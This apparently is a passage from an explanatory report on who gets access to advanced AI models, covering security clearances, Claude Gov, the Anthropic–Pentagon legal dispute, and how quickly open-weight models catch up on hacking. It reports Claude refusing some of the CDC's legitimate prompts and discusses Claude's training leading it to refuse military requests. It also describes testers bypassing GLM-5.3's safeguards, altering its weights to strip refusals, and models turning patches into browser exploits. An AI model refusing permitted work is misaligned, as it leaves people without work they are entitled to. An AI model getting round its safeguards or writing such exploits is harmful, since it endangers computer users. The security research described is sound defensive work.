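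Legal limits also affect how many people use a model's abilities. Users who asked Grok for undressed pictures of people needed only an account and a one-sentence request. After the restrictions, they would have had to find another service or install a model themselves, and many would not have bothered. Someone determined to make such pictures would have made the effort. The UK's possession offence may matter more to that person than any duty on xAI, but the police could enforce it only if they learned what was on his computer.

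## What government vetting and security clearance add

Governments restrict models by law and also help decide who may use the less restricted ones, but this may do less for an individual than people expect. An intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance who asks the Claude app about nerve agents at home will face the same safeguards as someone without a clearance.

Discussions of government access often confuse four kinds of permission:

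| Permission | Who grants it | What it gives someone who uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check by a company | The developer | A place in an access tier, such as Daybreak Blue |
| Joint review | The developer together with a government | A place in a tier that the developer does not fill on its own |
| Security clearance | A government | Eligibility to see classified information up to a given level |
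| Account on a classified network | The agency that runs the network | Use of whatever models the agency has installed there |

People normally need a security clearance to get an account on a classified network, but the clearance alone isn't enough. A freelance researcher can pass Anthropic's identity check with a photo ID and no clearance.

### How a clearance works

In the United States, people can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A government agency or one of its contractors has to need them for classified work and sponsor them. The analyst would have filled in a long questionnaire about her past, including foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators would have checked her answers and interviewed people who know her. Officials then decided whether to trust her, and the government keeps checking on her.

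The three main clearance levels depend on how much harm disclosing the information could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some intelligence programs require another approval besides the clearance.

A high enough level is still not sufficient, because the analyst also needs a reason connected with her work, known as a need to know. She may read a document d only if

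level(analyst) ≥ level(d) and need(analyst, d) = 1

To read a classified document, an official needs both a high enough clearance and duties that require that document. For example, a Top Secret clearance doesn't give an official who works on Iran the right to read a Secret file about submarines.

Neither condition concerns what a model refuses to do. As with access tiers, a user's status matters only if someone has provided a different model or different filters for her. An agency can require a clearance to use such a model, but the clearance doesn't create the model. A clearance can even reduce her freedom, because pasting a Secret report into a public chatbot for a summary would be a security violation.

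Companies can get clearances too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects, but employees who handle secrets still need their own clearances. In June 2025 the government separately approved Anthropic's model, Claude, for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

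Government users don't automatically get different answers from a model either. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

### Joint review of applicants

Government approval matters more directly in Specialized Access, the Anthropic tier with the fewest cyber restrictions. Help Net Security reports that its members may test power grids, payment systems, flight operating systems, telecom networks and government administrative networks. CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government vet each member together. Neither outlet names the agency involved or says whether it can veto an applicant.

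The government could contribute information that Anthropic lacks. The company can confirm that a testing firm exists and has the right certificates, but an intelligence agency might know that the firm's owner works for a foreign government. If Anthropic's check misses 10% of dishonest applicants and the government's misses 20%, the two together would miss

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

These rates are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two checks fail independently. If officials review only the documents Anthropic has already reviewed, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the combined rate will be closer to 10%.

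Joint review also gives one country's government influence over defenders elsewhere. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing covered organizations in more than fifteen countries. A European grid operator that now applies for Specialized Access may depend on American officials, who could refuse for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as a trade dispute.

### When the government withdraws access

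The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that a government can also take access away, including from people the developer has approved. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

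Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company replied that the demonstration it saw had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an interest in defending its safeguards,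 and outsiders can't tell who was right without the government's evidence.

The order applied to people based on their nationality, which is separate from the four permissions in the table. It covered a Canadian on Anthropic's staff but not an unvetted American. In practice both lost access, because Anthropic did not try to sort its users by nationality.

### Government testers

Governments also get less restricted models for testing. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and reported its findings in September 2026. If the classifiers had been on, they would have blocked requests and hidden what the model could do. The model's trained refusals can also hide its abilities, so government testers may need a helpful-only version too.

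Government testers also examine safeguards while they are switched on. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute and several private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber requests. The US government still suspended foreign access soon after the launch, so taking part in the tests did not commit it to accepting the result.

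The legal basis for this kind of testing is fairly weak in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) under an executive order of 2 June as voluntary. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through a centre in the Commerce Department. While the tests are voluntary, developers can decide whether to take part and presumably which version of the model to hand over.

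### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the closest thing to the popular idea of a secret, less censored model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduces it as a set of models for US national security agencies, available only to people who work in classified environments. The company says they refuse less when given classified information and are better at understanding intelligence documents and interpreting cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a source familiar with the product who said it can run in top-secret settings.

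Refusing less with classified information is a narrower change than refusing less in general. A chatbot can reasonably decline by default to work on a page stamped "Secret" from a member of the public, because the page may well have been leaked. The same default would make the model useless to an analyst whose documents nearly all carry that stamp. Anthropic's announcement gives no refusal rates for Claude Gov, so the size of the change is unknown.

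The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives more detail about the restrictions around the model:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Live safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt, but can't intervene |
| Usage policy, January 2026 | More restrictions | Allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
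| What Anthropic can see | Enough to detect misuse, with some exceptions | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |

No outside filter blocks Claude Gov's answers unless the agency adds one, so the model fits the second meaning of "fully uncensored" about as well as the copy of gpt-oss on the novelist's laptop. Anthropic can't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. A contract prohibits officials from using it for mass surveillance, but no outside software would stop them.

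Claude Gov doesn't fit the first meaning of "uncensored", since models that "refuse less" still refuse some requests. It probably doesn't fit the third either, because Anthropic decides what to encourage and discourage in training.

### Secrecy as a restriction

Even if a model like Claude Gov answered every question, it might lack the information its users wanted. Companies train public models mostly on text that people without clearances can read, so removing refusals doesn't help if the answer is in a classified file. Leaked documents are an exception. Although they normally remain classified, a model trained on online copies could reproduce them for anyone.

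Under the fourth meaning, a model is fully uncensored if no one has deliberately withheld knowledge from it. State secrets count against a model only if "no one" includes governments as well as the developer. By that standard, no public model is fully uncensored, and neither is any public library.

An agency could train a model on its secret files, but it would have to protect the result as carefully as the files themselves. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so anyone who could question the model might get secrets out of it. The cautious rule is that a model takes the highest level of anything it learned from:

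level(model) = the highest level(d) among its training documents

One Top Secret report among a million public web pages would then make the whole model Top Secret. A developer could no longer release it, and most government employees could not use it.

Need-to-know limits are even harder to preserve. If an agency trained one model on files from a hundred programs, an analyst who works on Iran could ask it about submarines, and training the model to refuse her would not reliably protect the files. It would be safer to keep secret documents in a separate database, as a provider could do with filtered knowledge, and add only the ones she may read to her prompt. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with this approach, since it describes Claude Gov as better at handling classified material and doesn't mention training on any.

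American law treats nuclear weapons information more strictly than other secrets. Information usually becomes classified only when an official decides that its release would cause harm, but under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons falls under secrecy rules from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this "born secret", and the government reads the law as covering even what a private citizen works out alone.

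In 1979, the government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had used unclassified sources. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped its case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never finally decided whether the Act's secrecy rule is constitutional. On the government's theory, a language model could produce classified information without having learned any, by correctly combining facts from published physics. It is unclear how the Act would apply to a model's answer.

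Under these rules, employees without the right clearance are not allowed to learn what makes a nuclear answer dangerous, but a company has to recognize dangerous answers to block them. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts tested Claude and gave the company a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine.

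Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. That figure doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier causes in ordinary use, where nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has a harmless reason. If the classifier flagged 1% of a million harmless conversations, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, perhaps far more than the number of real threats.

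In this case, people with clearances helped add a restriction. A nuclear weapons designer using the public Claude app would face the same classifier as a student, and she might break the law by explaining in the chat why she should be trusted.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the two bans that remained in Claude Gov's usage policy, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn they began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two bans.

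On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its models without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

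Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

The Pentagon's main argument is about who should control military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that this authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a ban. Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.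 This concern is reasonable because a commander has no time to negotiate an exception during an operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The reliability argument is stronger, since Anthropic has tested its models extensively and a mistake could kill people. The surveillance argument is more open to the Pentagon's objection, because a supplier would be using its contract to fill a gap that Congress could fill by law.

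Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The results conflict:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
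| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The differences in the first two rows come from the wording of the laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice. The disagreement about the Pentagon's motive is harder to explain, since the two cases arose from the same events.

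The California court noted that Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. It also cited April news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Neither fact suggests that officials really expected Anthropic to sabotage its own software.

The appeals court based its decision partly on how Claude might behave. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that an update would require replacing the whole model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving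 it. Those tests might miss something, but they make secret interference much harder.

The majority also relied on Claude's refusals at another agency, apparently in the CDC incident. Those refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov because the CDC was using the commercial version. The majority's broader point about training is more convincing. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

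If that is right, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have given the Pentagon an unrestricted model. The two bans were contract terms, and deleting them would not have changed the model's weights, so Claude could still have refused an officer's request because of its training. To prevent such refusals, the Pentagon would have to get Anthropic to retrain the model, or train its own with data and rules it chose.

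On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive.

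For now the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the law that the appeals court considered, but the California court's injunction blocks the other designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as binding. Mondaq adds that contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

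OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and says its contracts contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast quotes a July statement from OpenAI that rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Yet Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and in January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms.

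Both could be true if OpenAI's limits mostly repeat what the law already forbids, or if the Pentagon decides what they mean. For example, a ban on directing autonomous weapons might still allow a model to recommend targets for an officer to approve. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business.

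## Whether access limits hold when similar models are public

Companies and governments can decide who uses Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Cyber only while nobody can download a model that does the same work. Critics of vetting argue that this never lasts long, because open-weight models catch up within months, anyone can alter them, and no one can recall the copies. If they are right, vetting decides only who gets a powerful, lightly filtered model first.

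### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the lag by comparing an open-weight model with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that performed as well

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

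One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for a security expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of 131 days. V4-Pro lagged by five months.

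In the other test, models had to break into simulated company networks without help. One network involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Nobody defends the networks during the test, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

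AISI warns against drawing conclusions from these results about abilities in other areas, such as biology. The results also don't show when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in April 2026. A lag only measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now, and the next level may take longer to match.

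Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag of any single model is much less certain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

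Other estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to Opus 4.6, as the British institute had, but matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. In that study, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months. Open-weight models should therefore manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

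The newest figure is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, published in October 2026. By then, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
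| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; general | 4 months; 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tests and models differ. They might all be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

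### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after training it on hacking exercises. Until then, open-weight models had done much worse than the leading US models on the hardest hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test that included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, scored 32%, according to CAISI.

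Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from the public in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. On an internal Anthropic test of taking over programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%.

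In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own account of the tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the restricted release gave defenders a head start, but that similar models "have now arrived." They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. When they altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove refusals, its refusal rate fell to 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

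GLM-5.3's weights became public around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a shorter gap than Barry's 6 to 7 months. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's comparison is based on writing exploits, which Z.ai may have trained the model to do especially well. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter rules, so it has reasons to stress the danger of a rival's free model, but it gains nothing commercially by announcing that the rival has nearly caught up.

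Anyone who downloads a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, twenty times the memory that the smaller gpt-oss model needs. Running the altered model at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. This excludes people who only have a laptop, but a criminal group can rent the machines.

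The full model might not be necessary either. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. Kumari puts the cost at $20.40.

Before GLM-5.3 was released, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 would help them, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). People who can get help from an open model have less reason to lie to OpenAI when applying for access.

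### What a few months buy defenders

A lag is useful if defenders can find old flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed before attackers have an equally good model. Let L be the lag in months, f the time needed to find and repair a flaw, and m the time in which half of the remaining computers install the repair. When attackers catch up, the share of computers still exposed is

0.5^((L − f) ÷ m)

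The table assumes that the repair is ready on the first day, so that f = 0. The installation times are invented:

| Half of the remaining computers install the repair every | Exposed after two weeks | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 25% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Month | 73% | 6% | 1% |
| Three months | 90% | 40% | 20% |

If finding and repairing the flaw takes two months, a four-month lag leaves 25% of the computers in the middle row exposed and 63% of those in the last. Several months is ample for a browser that updates itself but short for a hospital with old equipment. The two-week column matters because Z.ai gave selected security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the plan when the company announced it. Two weeks is enough time to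 find some flaws but not to install many repairs.

Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview well. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the company had found with the model. Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*, counts 423 security fixes for the browser in April 2026, up from 31 a year earlier. Only three of the 271 flaws were serious enough for their own entry in the public register of flaws, so the total exaggerates how much safer the browser became. Still, Mozilla released these fixes about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

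Buntz also quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance on organizations that already know about many of their weaknesses but leave the less urgent ones unfixed because the urgent ones take up all their staff's time. A better tool for finding flaws would only add to the list of repairs waiting to be made, and a longer lag would help only if the organization hired people to make them.

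The lag gives much less protection against attackers who study published patches, each of which shows where a flaw was. Writing an exploit from a patch used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to do so for 16 of 25 flaws, so an organization that installed patches every month would usually have been in time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that Anthropic gave six Claude models 18 Firefox patches. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into working exploits in about twelve hours. It finished the first within an hour of the patch being published, 18 days before the patched version of Firefox reached users. The best of the other models, Opus 4.8, built two.

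By October an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used published fixes to attack six Firefox releases that did not yet include them, for about $1,000 each. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and let a web page read files on the visitor's computer. Mozilla now releases minor updates every week, but an attacker who needs two days can still have an attack ready before the next update.

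All six attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found months after Mozilla had searched the same browser with Mythos Preview. So the head start helped remove many flaws, but not enough to stop GLM-5.3. More encouragingly, Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on a similar attack on Chrome and failed.

Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October and is changing how it publishes fixes. An attacker usually has to get through two layers of the browser's defenses, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Mozilla plans to avoid publishing fixes for both layers at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the other. This takes little effort and helps against attackers using any model, vetted or not.

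### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI can close a Daybreak account in minutes, but Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.3 because the model's weights are public. For this reason, AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible."

10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each uncensored original. The people who make the originals and those who repackage them as compressed copies are mostly different, since only 24% of makers also repackage. Nobody seems to coordinate them, and some repackagers take requests from the public.

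Suppose a site has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each version of a model, independently of the others. If there is an original and two copies, the chance that at least one of the three survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Popular models are harder to remove. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, or roughly nine each. With nine copies, the chance that at least one version survives rises to 65%.

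Closing the three accounts that hold 52% of the 8,164 copies would remove more than 4,000 at once, so deletions wouldn't really be independent. About 3,900 copies would remain, spread over some 1,000 other accounts, and the originals would not be affected. One of the three accounts holds mostly ordinary models, so closing it would mostly remove those.

Deleting files from the largest site would also leave many users unaffected. Of the 1,643 programs that 10a Labs found, 43% mention a different model library in their instructions, and only 14% mention direct downloads from the largest site. Deleting files from either source would not remove copies already on private computers.

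But most of these models are small, and the pattern may not hold for one the size of GLM-5.3. Storing and sharing 320 gigabytes costs more than sharing a model that fits on a laptop, so fewer people will do it. That could slow the spread of the most capable altered models, although a determined group needs only one copy.

### Breaches of restricted access

Vetting can also fail while the restricted model is still more capable than public ones. An impostor might pass the checks, a thief might take over an approved account, or an approved employee might misuse their own. In April 2026 there were reports that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, but these need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

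Even without a confirmed case, some breaches are likely once enough people have access. If each of N accounts has a probability c of falling into the wrong hands in a year, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − c)^N

With an invented c of 0.001, 40 accounts give a 4% chance and 3,000 accounts give a 95% chance. Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic's approach looks much safer by this measure, but if each of the 40 organizations gave access to 75 employees, Anthropic's current limit for Red Team Access, there would also be 3,000 accounts.

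OpenAI requires hardware security keys for individual accounts. The keys make stolen passwords much less useful, but they don't stop a disgruntled employee who has one. Monitoring is the main defense against insiders, and it works best when the provider can read their prompts. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more identity and account checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking, according to The Vanguard USA.

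A breached account does less lasting damage than a public release because the thief does not get the model's weights. If someone stole the weights, the restricted model would be as hard to recall as a publicly released one, and vetting users does not protect against such a theft.

### Complaints from people kept out or held back

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, is too weak, according to a summary in The Vanguard USA. They said its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Blue users could complete almost none of the requests that the Red models handled, which supports the researchers' complaint, at least for advanced work.

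OpenAI says such work belongs in Daybreak Red. That helps only people who are admitted, and even some Red members have to wait because OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to them gradually, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*.

The researchers' complaint gets stronger as open-weight models improve. The earlier calculation of whether to answer everyone depended partly on H, the harm of helping an attacker. H falls once attackers can download a model that gives the same help, because one more answer then does them little good. OpenAI should then relax the limits on Blue for any task that GLM-5.3 does well, but it has less reason to relax them for tasks that only GPT-6 Cyber can do.

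Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders secure their systems. It is often cheaper too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

Privacy is another reason to prefer a downloaded model. A bank that uses a hosted model to look for weaknesses in its code has to send that code to the provider, whereas a model on its own machines sends nothing back. OpenAI told customers that they can still opt out of having their Daybreak use become training data, according to CyberScoop's reporting in The Vanguard USA, but a company can store data without training on it. Anthropic's plan to let some customers keep the records in their own cloud storage goes further. But a provider that sees less also catches less misuse, so neither company can both fully satisfy these customers and supervise them.

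People without access to Mythos Preview objected that so few organizations had it. OpenAI made the same criticism when it announced its own program in April. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that the model was too good at exploiting flaws to release widely. OpenAI promised access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it also began by giving its most permissive model to a small vetted group, which did not include US government agencies, according to Axios.

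Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals, which answers part of this complaint. Foreign organizations have a more lasting complaint, because the American order of June 2026 cut off users for weeks based on their nationality, and evidence about their work would not have helped. Since nobody can switch off an open-weight model, a European power company has good reason to keep one in reserve, even if it is weaker.

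OpenAI can also reply that outsiders benefit from repairs without having access to the model. The company searched the Linux operating system and prepared repairs for 948 possible flaws, at a cost of $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support security professionals in the program who protect infrastructure such as power grids. This work is useful for widely shared software but does nothing for a small company's own payroll program, which OpenAI has no reason to examine.

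The broadest complaint is that a "very small set of entities" determines what is acceptable, as the developer of the program that removes refusals told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public. OpenAI responds with identity checks and monitoring, and says it aims to make its tools as widely available as it safely can. Anthropic publishes what evidence applicants need to provide. Both approaches are better than choosing partners privately, but the companies still write the rules and judge the applications.

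As a compromise, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 early to partners it chose, then gave up control over access after two weeks. Others had to depend on its judgment only for those two weeks, but attackers got the model on the same day as the defenders Z.ai had not chosen.
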